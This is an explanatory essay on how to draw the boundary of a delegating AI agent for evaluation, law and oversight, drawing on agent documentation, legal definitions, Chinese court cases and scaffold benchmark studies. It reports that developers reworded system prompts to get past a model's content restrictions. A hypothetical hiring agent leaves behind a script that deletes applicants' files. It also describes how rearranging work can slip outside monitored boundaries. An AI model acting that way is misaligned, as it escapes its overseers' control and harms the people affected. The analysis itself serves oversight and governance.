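# Where an AI System Ends for Evaluation, Liability and Oversight

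## What parts make up an AI agent that delegates?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal. It might search files, run code or send messages, and it continues until the task is complete or something stops it. Many agents can also delegate work to copies of themselves, another company's model, or an ordinary script that keeps running after the agent has stopped. Delegation makes it hard to say where one AI system ends.

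Several groups still need to decide what counts as part of an agent. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities have to choose what to test. Legislators attach duties to "AI systems" and need a way to count them. Courts have to attribute a harm to someone, and people monitoring an agent have to know whose activity to watch. These groups draw the boundary in different places, and rearranging the work can often move part of it outside whichever boundary applies.

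An AI model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture that runs them. By itself, it turns text into more text. An AI system is one or more models plus the interface, configuration and other parts that let them act on an environment. Many of these other parts belong to the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The scaffold is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Laws and standards have their own definitions, but these do not always make the boundaries clear. For example, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that calling a model "a core component of an AI system" leaves open which parts belong to the model.

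### One agent at work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes detailed documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, and for a toolkit that lets customers build other agents on the same machinery. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
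2. The model produces text. Some of that text may be a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to read a file, say, or run a command.
3. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules, runs the tool if the rules allow it, and collects the result.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.
5. When a reply contains no tool calls, the loop ends and the user gets that reply.

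In Anthropic's worked example, an agent is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. It takes four turns: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. By default, there is no limit on the number of turns or the money spent.

GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for its Copilot agent. Each pass through the loop makes exactly one call to the model, which receives the full history every time, so the scaffold supplies any continuity between steps. Even a single agent with no helpers can be split between two companies. In the hosting set-up Anthropic documents, the scaffold runs inside the customer's own container and calls the model on Anthropic's servers.

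### Calls that start other agents

Claude Code has a tool named Agent. When the model's output contains a call to it, the scaffold starts another loop with its own context, which is the text available to the model. The agent that delegates the work is the orchestrator, and the agent it starts is a subagent. Each running copy of a model with its own context is an instance.

Very little passes between the orchestrator and a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the orchestrator can pass the subagent only a prompt. The subagent also loads its own instructions, its tool definitions and usually the project's instruction files, but it gets none of the earlier conversation unless it is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Only the subagent's final message goes back to the orchestrator. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents,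 likewise treats the interface between the two as fundamentally a prompt, and adds that the orchestrator doesn't need information about how the subagent works inside. This makes it easy to switch the subagent to a different model without changing much for the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends sending some tasks to faster, cheaper models such as Haiku.

Subagents can start subagents of their own, so one request can produce a delegation tree, the record of which agent or program started or called which others. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main agent and 20 subagents running at once, with no spending limit. Anthropic confirms these defaults, and sets no limit on how many subagents a session can start in total. Sessions in a mode called "ultracode" are exempt from the cap of 20. Resuming a finished subagent takes up a slot but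 is never refused, so resumed subagents can push the number running past 20.

Limits on subagents also change over time, and products count them differently. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party guide, reports that subagents could not start others until 9 June 2026, when the permitted depth became five. OpenClaw allows each agent five active children by default, while Kimi-Code, an open-source coding agent, allows 128 subagents at once (Ding, Wang and colleagues, *MS-Eval*, 2026). A rule that mentioned "more than twenty agents" would mean something different in each of these products.

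The model's output, not the user, usually determines when subagents start and how many there are. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and Claude Code in its standard configuration instructs that model not to call the Agent tool unless asked. The same request could therefore produce one agent or a dozen, depending on the version of the product.

"Tree" is a simplification. In the agent teams that Anthropic describes, members share a task list and message each other directly, which looks more like a network. The orchestrator can also be a program instead of a model. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains how Claude can write a JavaScript program that determines which agents run next, up to 16 at once by default and 1,000 per run, under limits separate from those on ordinary subagents. The model has then written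 part of its own scaffold, which is how Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) advertises the feature. Some of the scaffold may therefore not exist yet when an evaluator wants to inspect it before a run.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, whether the recipient is another agent, a human or a specialist model with no real agency. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may access, points out that an agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, and that the resulting chains form only while the program runs, so nobody can list them in advance.

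Tomašev and colleagues mostly set aside tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine, which they say need care but have a much more limited scope. That is reasonable if the concern is whether a delegate is competent, but less so if it is what happens after the agent has stopped. A subagent working in the background can leave a command running after its own turn ends. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes recurring Claude Code tasks that expire after seven days, as well as cloud "routines" that run without an open session, with the user's machine switched off, and without asking permission. Both call a model each time they run. A plain script on a server's scheduler runs without calling a model, and the expiry date on Claude Code's own tasks doesn't stop it.

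### A hiring agent

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring agent, using a scaffold it wrote itself and a model from laboratory A. A recruiter buys the agent and asks it to fill a vacancy. The orchestrator, which runs on A's model, starts five subagents to read applications. The subagents run on a smaller model distilled from A's, meaning it was trained on the outputs of A's model. The orchestrator also sends interview transcripts to a model from laboratory B, which returns scores.

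Before finishing, the orchestrator writes a short script and schedules it to run after the closing date. Days later, when no model is running, the script rejects everyone who applied late and deletes files, including family photographs, from the cloud folders they had shared with the recruiter.

The recruiter is the principal here, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Under the EU AI Act, the vendor would be a provider because it developed the system and put it on the market. The recruiter would be a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

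### Five places to draw the line

| Boundary | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The weights | A's model, the distilled model and B's model, as three separate things | Prompts, tools, permissions, the script |
| The model with its scaffold | A's model with the vendor's prompts, tools, memory and permission rules; each subagent is a further unit of the same kind | B's model, which is just a tool from here; the script once it is on the scheduler |
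| The delegation tree of one run | The orchestrator, the five subagents, the calls to B's model and the act of scheduling the script | The deletions, unless the record stays open after the run; the recruiter's other runs |
| Everything one deployer operates | All the recruiter's runs, its other software, and the script on the day it fires | The laboratories' models, which the recruiter uses but does not operate; the same product at other recruiters |
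| The company | If the company is the vendor: the product, its staff, its testing and its monitoring, across all customers | The recruiter, A and B, which are companies of their own |

The number of systems in the example depends on which boundary is used. There are three if we count sets of weights, four if we count companies, and six if we count models in scaffolds (the orchestrator and its five subagents). The whole tree counts as one system, as does the recruiter's whole operation, however many vacancies it fills.

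The weights are the most clearly defined unit but the least helpful for explaining the photographs. The weights and scaffold together are closer to what people use. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that for agents the prompt formats, settings and execution context are part of what a test measures. But the scaffold includes the tool that starts subagents, so it is unclear whether the subagents are part of the unit or separate from it. The table lists them separately, though including them would also be defensible.

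*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked example of using the company as the boundary. It applies hazard-analysis methods of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power to a coding agent working inside a generic AI laboratory. It sets the system boundary at the developer's organisational boundary, so the system includes the people who review the agent's code and the policies they follow. The paper acknowledges that drawing such boundaries is a matter of judgement and that other analysts might well model the same sources differently. Choosing the company is also easy in this case because the developer and the user are the same company. With four organisations involved, an analyst would still have to decide which company to use.

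### Five ways to rearrange the work

The hiring agent makes five moves, each of which carries work across at least one of these lines.

- Start subagents. The reading of applications moves out of the orchestrator's context into five others. Anyone who looks only at the orchestrator sees five prompts and five summaries.
- Call an outside model. Laboratory B's model does the scoring, so a test of A's model, or an inspection of laboratory A, misses it.
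- Split a task. The recruiter's request becomes reading, scoring and rejecting, and no single part amounts to "hiring". The split can go further than subagents do. If the recruiter ran each stage as a separate session under a separate account, no delegation tree would join them.
- Distil a smaller model. The subagents have some of the abilities of A's model but different weights. A rule that names A's model does not obviously reach them.
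- Leave a program behind. The script acts when the run is over and no model is involved.

People can split a task among agents or workflows in good faith. Anthropic tells users who want to approve work between stages to run each stage as its own workflow, which is sensible advice but also splits the task. Subagents keep clutter out of the main context and let work proceed in parallel, and smaller models are cheaper. Somebody trying to escape a rule would do much the same things as somebody trying to save money, so you often can't tell the motive from the arrangement alone.

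### Delegation-invariant definitions

A definition is delegation-invariant if it gives the same answer no matter how the work is divided among agents, models and programs. The test is to hold fixed who asked for the work, what the work was and what effects it had, then make each of the five moves and see whether the answer changes. A rule that applies whenever "an AI model rejects a job applicant" fails this test. It applies if the orchestrator sends the rejections itself, but arguably not if the orchestrator writes a script that sends the same rejections to the same people a week later.

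The same task can run with or without delegation. Ding and colleagues took 166 office-type tasks and compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate, using the same scaffold for both. They judged that 77 of the tasks needed no subagents and that 89 would benefit from them. Delegation generally raised costs. It improved success and speed for most of the open-source models they tried, but worsened both for the closed-source ones. An operator might therefore turn delegation on or off for price or quality alone, and under a definition that counted agents, the answer would change each time.

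Claude Code's optional spending cap is a modest example of a measure that does better. It adds every subagent's requests to a single total, so work moved into subagents still counts towards the cap. The limit of 20 simultaneous subagents doesn't work this way, because one agent can do the same work in sequence without coming near the limit. But the spending cap only handles the move into subagents. It would presumably not count a bill from laboratory B or anything the script did the following week.

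Invariance alone is a weak requirement, because a definition that treated all the software in the world as one system would satisfy it and be useless. It is also somewhat hard to say what counts as "the same work". A distilled model may read applications less well than the model it came from, in which case the recruiter has changed both the work and what carries it out.

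## How do laws and standards separate a model from a system?

Most official definitions of an "AI system" descend from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by way of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an international organisation of mostly high-income countries. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, by Sun, Parker and colleagues, traces the wording from one document to the next and finds that "model" grew vaguer along the way. That vagueness matters because the EU now puts different duties on suppliers of models and suppliers of systems.

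### From a textbook to the OECD

In their third edition (2009), Russell and Norvig describe an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They separate the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program, the actual software that carries out the mapping. They then write the whole thing as a sum:

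agent = architecture + program

"Architecture" here means the physical equipment: sensors, actuators and a computing device. (With neural networks, the same word means the layout of the calculations.)

A "model" in this scheme is much smaller, consisting only of knowledge about how the world works. Many agents have no model, but some keep one so they can guess at what they can't see. Sun and colleagues give the example of food decaying in a closed fridge. The model predicts that the food has gone off, and a different part of the agent decides what to do about it.

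The OECD adopted most of this in 2019, when it published the work of its expert group on AI. *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* describes an AI system as having sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that turns sensor input into output for the actuators. The operational logic is nearly identical to Russell and Norvig's agent function. The model is still separate from this logic and is an "actionable representation" of the system's environment.

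The OECD's 2019 text, however, implies that every AI system has a model, while Russell and Norvig gave one only to some agents. The OECD also allowed people to serve as sensors and actuators, so a credit-scoring program may form a complete system only together with the bank employee who approves the loan. If this is applied literally to the hiring agent, the recruiter could be part of the system.

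The OECD's 2022 revision caused more problems. The OECD (2022) wanted a "user-friendly tool" to help policymakers compare AI systems in use, and "AI model" became one of its five headings. To simplify the old diagram, the drafters merged several boxes and put "AI model" where "operational logic" had been, with input flowing into it directly from the environment. But the accompanying text still defined a model as a representation. It also described a model as something that "interacts with" environments, which Sun and colleagues consider a plain mistake because other parts of the system do the acting.

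They use a recommendation service to show what was lost. The model captures what users like, while other components collect live data about those users and apply business rules, such as moving paid promotions up the list. If the model includes everything between the system's input and its output, it is unclear where the paid promotions belong.

By 2024 the OECD had to deal with a kind of AI that didn't fit the old definition at all. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which action to take, without building any picture of its environment. The OECD could have accepted that such systems have no model. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum widened the word instead, and Sun and colleagues find five senses of "model" in it:

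- a core component that makes inferences
- a representation of something
- any function from inputs to outputs
- a simulation of how the environment changes
- the policy that picks the next action

The policy is roughly what Russell and Norvig called the agent function. Over fifteen years, the meaning of "model" had widened from a part that predicts to one that may also decide.

The OECD's decision to add new senses of "model" is defensible, but keeping the old ones alongside them was a mistake. Language models do decide things, and engineers call them models mainly because the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, came out of research on modelling language. A definition that kept to the 2009 sense would have excluded the most important models in use.

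The 2019 definition required an AI system to abstract its perceptions into models. The 2024 wording drops the word "model" and requires only that a system infer from its input how to generate outputs. The memorandum states that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and that the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", which it leaves to each jurisdiction. This is reasonable for a non-binding text, but legislators later used much the same wording in binding ones.

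### ISO, NIST and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the AI vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, defines an AI system as "an engineered system" and a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, which is broad enough to include a globe. NIST, the US standards agency, adapted the system definition in its 2023 risk management framework from the OECD's 2019 text and from ISO's. The OECD quoted ISO's definition of a model in its 2024 memorandum. It revised its own system definition with the EU's draft law in mind, while the EU moved its final text closer to the OECD's. Because these bodies largely copied each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

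Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which may adapt after deployment. The system must have an objective, stated or not, and infer from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. The output must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

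The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the AI Act's definition element by element. For example, "machine-based" covers quantum computers, and even biological systems if they provide computing capacity. Such elements help distinguish an AI system from other things, but they don't show where one AI system ends and another begins, just as a definition of "house" can exclude tents without settling whether the garage is part of the house.

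The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems most clearly in Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble. Under the recital, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, "such as for example a user interface". JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act has no general definition of an AI model. The Act defines only a "general-purpose AI model", and that definition uses the term "an AI model" without explaining it.

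The European Commission and the OECD have both applied their existing definitions to agents. The Commission's help desk for the Act treats those definitions as sufficient. It advises that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) maps the features of agents onto the OECD's existing definition. An agent is therefore normally an AI system, but neither body provides a way to count the systems in a delegation tree.

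### A test for what belongs to the model

Sun and colleagues propose their own test for separating a model from a system. They searched three databases for academic papers from 2012 onwards in which a word like "definition" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym, then screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, mainly from the EU, the United States and China. These sources contained 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The database search covered only work in English, so European and OECD sources dominate.

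The test depends much more on a close reading of one passage in the OECD's 2024 memorandum than on those 896 papers. Sun and colleagues take three criteria from the passage. A part belongs to the model if it is a core component for making inferences, its parameters change during training, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduce these to two, requiring that the part be a component of the system and that it consist of trained parameters. They also include the architecture in the model, since parameters can't produce anything without a specification of how to combine them.

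Everything else belongs only to the system, including the interface, the configuration and any "additional components".

| Part | Part of the model? | Why |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Weights | Yes | They are the trained parameters |
| System prompt | No | It is text that goes into the model |
| Retrieval database (documents the system looks up while answering) | No | It holds data, not trained parameters |
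| Input or output filter | Sometimes | Some filters follow written rules and others are trained |
| LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts a frozen model) | Yes | It is trained and does nothing without the model |
| Mixture-of-experts model (a network that sends each piece of input to a few of its sub-networks) | Yes, all of it as one model | The sub-networks produce a single inference together |

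The test is weakest on filters. It could count a trained filter as part of the model, but elsewhere Sun and colleagues class filters as parts of the system. The most natural way to reconcile these is probably to treat a trained filter as a separate model within the same system, since it can usually run without the first model.

Commercial labels don't help much in separating a model from a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4. Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, though the document covers product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues argue that selling a model and its filters as one package doesn't make the filters part of the model, and that the seller still has a model supplier's obligations.

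For mixture-of-experts models, Sun and colleagues group trained parts into one model when the parts work together on a single inference and can't be used separately. This rule matters for delegation because a subagent's model can run without the orchestrator's, so the two count separately if their weights differ. Under the same rule, a company has one model if it trains a router and three specialist networks together, but four if it trains them separately and connects them afterwards, even if customers can't tell the difference. The count reflects how the company built the product, which is fine for describing the product but awkward if a legal duty depends on the number.

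The test also treats a developer who attaches a LoRA adapter as changing the model, but one who rewrites the system prompt as changing only the system, even if the new prompt has a much larger effect on the AI's behaviour.

### The AlienChat case

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose users chatted with AI characters. Its developers connected it to an overseas language model and wrote and revised system prompts to get past that model's restrictions on sexual content. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (扬子晚报, 2026) reports the trial court's findings. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and it took in 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 chats, from 141 of those users, as obscene.

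In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two developers of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The defence had argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the language model and that the app merely exposed it. The court instead considered the developers' work around the model, including the prompts, safety settings and interaction design. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion using their own definitions, because the developers changed the system but not the model. They don't claim that clearer definitions would have changed the verdict.

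Both developers appealed. In January 2026 the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing to wait for expert opinions on the technology (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). On 3 December 2026 the court left both sentences unchanged but changed the offence from "producing" obscene materials for profit to "producing and disseminating" them (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*).

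刘 recounts that prosecutors charged the developers with "disseminating", but the trial court convicted them of "producing". The choice between those two verbs is close to a criminal-law version of the question of how to separate a model from a system. If the app had merely passed on what another company's model wrote, "disseminating" would be the better description. The appeal court kept "producing", so it evidently regarded the developers as makers of the text, even though another company's model had generated it. News reports of the ruling don't give the court's reasoning, so it is hard to know how the judges understood the technical questions.

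A second Chinese case ended the same way. 法治日报's *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a court in Yuyao convicted six people over a service that sold sexual chats and images, with sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. The judge explained that a generative model is not in itself a criminal tool, but that the defendants had "trained" this one to become one. According to the report, they rewrote system prompts, used character cards to steer the conversation and added an image generator. Under Sun and colleagues' test, none of these methods necessarily changes a model. The loose use of "trained" did not affect the outcome, because the court was deciding who controlled the output. Users picked the characters and typed the requests, but only within a framework that the defendants had built.

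Both courts could fairly easily tell who had control, because the developers had deliberately broken the model's safety limits to make money. Neither court had to divide blame between a careless app developer and a careless model supplier.

### Remedies aimed at one layer

A regulator can also find a problem in one layer and act on another. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for collecting the personal data it had used for training. The service returned the following month, after OpenAI had added disclosures and ways for users to exercise their rights. OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated any personal data from earlier training. The order applied to the service, but anything the model had learned from those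 data was in its weights. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model, but if ChatGPT had run on another company's model, the authority would have been ordering changes from a company that couldn't retrain the model.

Clearview AI sells facial recognition that it built with photographs from public websites. Its system converts each face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and compares new pictures with a database of stored faceprints. In 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement barred it from giving most private companies in the United States access to the database but allowed it to sell the recognition algorithm without the database. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia objected to the stored faceprints as biometric data, and Clearview can't operate there.

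The settlement is the less clear-cut example. It missed a layer in the sense that it did not cover an algorithm Clearview had trained on scraped photographs. But a buyer of the algorithm alone has to supply their own collection of face images, and most of the threat to privacy probably came from Clearview's database.

### Do an agent's tools belong to the system?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions leave some questions open. One is when a modified model becomes a new one, for which the European Commission has suggested a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Another is whether a model stays the same if someone changes the formulas its artificial neurons apply but not its weights. They also reconsider whether the data in retrieval databases might lie outside the system. For agents, the most important open question is whether the tools available to them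 are part of the system.

In the hiring agent, Laboratory A's model and the vendor's prompts are inside the system under any interpretation. The distilled model that runs the subagents has its own trained parameters, so it is a second model, and a system may contain several models. It is harder to say whether Laboratory B's model is inside the system, because the orchestrator reaches it through a tool call.

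If tools are part of the system, B's model is a third model inside the vendor's product. Otherwise, B's scores are input from the environment, like a reference from a former employer. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists as high-risk those systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain job, and B's model does much of the assessing. If tools are excluded from the system, the vendor could try to argue that its own system only collects the applications and passes on the results.

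Sun and colleagues suggest a more practical question for regulators, which is whether something is a separable unit with a distinct actor in control of it. This works quite well for B's model, which laboratory B trains and runs, but badly for the script that deletes the photographs. The script contains no trained parameters and infers nothing, so by itself it is probably not an AI system under Article 3(1). It could be an output of the hiring system, like an email. In that case the system's part ended when the orchestrator handed the script to the scheduler, and the deletions happened later in the environment. Or it could be one of the "additional components" in Sun and colleagues' definition, which would mean that part of the system was still running days later with no model in use. Asking who controls the script leads to the recruiter, whose account it runs under and who may not know it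 exists.

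## What is being tested when an AI agent is evaluated?

An evaluator has to decide whether an agent's tools belong to the AI system before starting, because the agent needs some set of tools to attempt a task, although a court can sometimes leave the question open. Most evaluations of agents use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The evaluator also has to choose a scaffold and limits on the number of steps and tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and the usual measure of how much work a model has done. All of these choices affect the score, but leaderboards usually list it under the model's name alone.

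Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, when it runs in a standard scaffold named SEAL, and 55.4% when it runs in Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a software vendor. The 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread between the six leading models when all of them use SEAL. Anyone who compared one company's score in Claude Code with another's in SEAL could easily misjudge which model is better. It is hard to know which part of Claude Code accounts for the extra points, because different teams built the two scaffolds and they differ in many ways at once.

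### Controlled comparisons

Several groups tried to measure the effect in 2026 by running the same models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and put each in three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold neither manages long contexts nor retries failed tool calls. The improved one compresses the context and retries failed calls. The full one also checks the model's work at each step, detects when the agent is repeating itself and can return to an earlier state. Each combination made two attempts at each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro.

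| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold | Range for the model |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Range for the scaffold | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Each of the three models came first in one of the scaffolds. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

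That ratio shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the researchers picked similar models and dissimilar scaffolds, which made a large ratio close to guaranteed. They don't claim it holds generally, and limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability. Some of the reshuffling may also be noise, since Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

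In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three open-source scaffolds that programmers already use: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They gave all three largely the same system prompt and ran two models on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks with the three scaffolds, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest difference between scaffolds with the same model was 8 points, and with only 50 tasks, most of the differences are indistinguishable from zero.

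The difference in token use was much larger. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was similar with MiniMax.

A ratio of forty is probably too high. The agents took similar numbers of turns, and Goose's totals average only 550 to 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold that sends the model the whole history every turn would normally use thousands. Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own count, and they list accounting differences among the likely causes of the gap. They argue that the ratio still holds because it is based on totals, but totals are comparable only if they include the same things. Goose may not count text it resends.

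The scaffolds also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions 14 times across the two models, while the other two scaffolds never did. That difference would matter a great deal to someone who has to check an agent's work, but it doesn't show up in the pass rate.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with four scaffolds, four main models and six benchmarks. They recorded 52,168 runs, with four attempts at each task. For each run, they recorded separately whether the agent solved the task and whether it finished cleanly, meaning it stopped normally and left something to grade.

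On 45 software tasks, MiniMax M3 averaged 63% in OpenCode and 31% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 32% in OpenCode and 36% in Codex CLI. MiniMax did much better than DeepSeek in OpenCode but slightly worse in Codex CLI.

On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 averaged 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI, even though every run finished cleanly. In OpenCode it averaged 70, though only 88% of runs finished cleanly. The researchers looked for runs in which the model reasoned about taking an action and then produced neither an action nor visible text. They found this in 40.5% of runs in a third scaffold, Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12. But those runs scored only slightly lower than other Pi CLI runs, so the missing actions can't account for most of the gap with OpenCode.

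The question in the paper's subtitle is whether the model or the harness is to blame. For Kimi on ClawMark, the problem is the combination of the model and Codex CLI. Kimi does well in OpenCode, and the three other models that the researchers ran on ClawMark in Codex CLI score between 58 and 74.

### How far a ranking of models can be trusted

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, approached the problem statistically. They took 30,859 existing runs from 22 benchmarks and asked whether a ranking would hold up under new tasks and new scaffolds. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a pupil from the luck of the questions and the examiner. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is:

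reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

M is how much the models consistently differ. MT is how much a model's advantage changes across tasks, MS is how much it changes across scaffolds, and R is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Reliability runs from 0 to 1.

Adding tasks shrinks every term divided by t but does not change MS/s. The nine benchmarks in the main dataset use only two or three scaffolds each, so even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

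Across those nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. When the same runs are used to rank combinations of model and scaffold, reliability rises to between 0.935 and 0.994, because differences between scaffolds become part of what the benchmark measures. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which agent to use but not to which model is best. These estimates are rough because so few scaffolds were tested. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how similar the model rankings are under two different scaffolds, and their estimate for Online-Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

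### Why the studies disagree

Vats and Golev found that changing the scaffold moved the pass rate by at most 8 points. In *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 goes from 13% in Pi CLI to 87% in Codex CLI on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. On VitaBench, which simulates service requests over several turns, the same model stays between 45% and 51% in all four scaffolds. Both results come from the same experimenters, model and scaffolds, so the choice of tasks alone could explain most of the disagreement between studies. Managing a long context is a large part of what a scaffold does, so it makes sense that the scaffold matters most where the context is longest.

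The choice of scaffolds also affects the result. An experiment that starts from a bare scaffold leaves more room for improvement than one that uses three mature products and a shared prompt. There is no agreed way to draw a fair sample of scaffolds, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of variance depends on the sample.

Averages can also hide the scaffold's effect. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. Two agents that each pass 50% of tasks could therefore be good at rather different tasks. This matters to evaluators looking for dangerous abilities, who usually care about a few particular tasks rather than the average.

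Small differences between agents' scores may be due to chance. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times under the same settings. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A comparison based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Benchmarks with many tasks average out some of this noise, so the problem is worst for a company testing an agent on a single job of its own, such as screening applications.

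### When a result stops applying

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. People then change that configuration, often within weeks, so it helps to know which changes would affect the result.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the token budgets on five benchmarks well beyond the usual level. It kept one simple scaffold, let the six models summarise earlier work when the context filled up, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. It also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget.

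| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain (points) | One long run | Ten short runs, same total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
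| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains vary a lot between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems. The scoring is also generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct. In half of the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues looked at the runs without feedback and counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Those conditions are closer to ordinary use, where nobody tells the agent which of its answers is correct.

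The results for hacking are more worrying. On a set of 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the test did not reach any model's limit. Newer models also tend to make better use of large token budgets, so a test at a fixed small budget will understate progress by more with each generation. Laws that count only training compute also leave out the extra computation used when a model runs.

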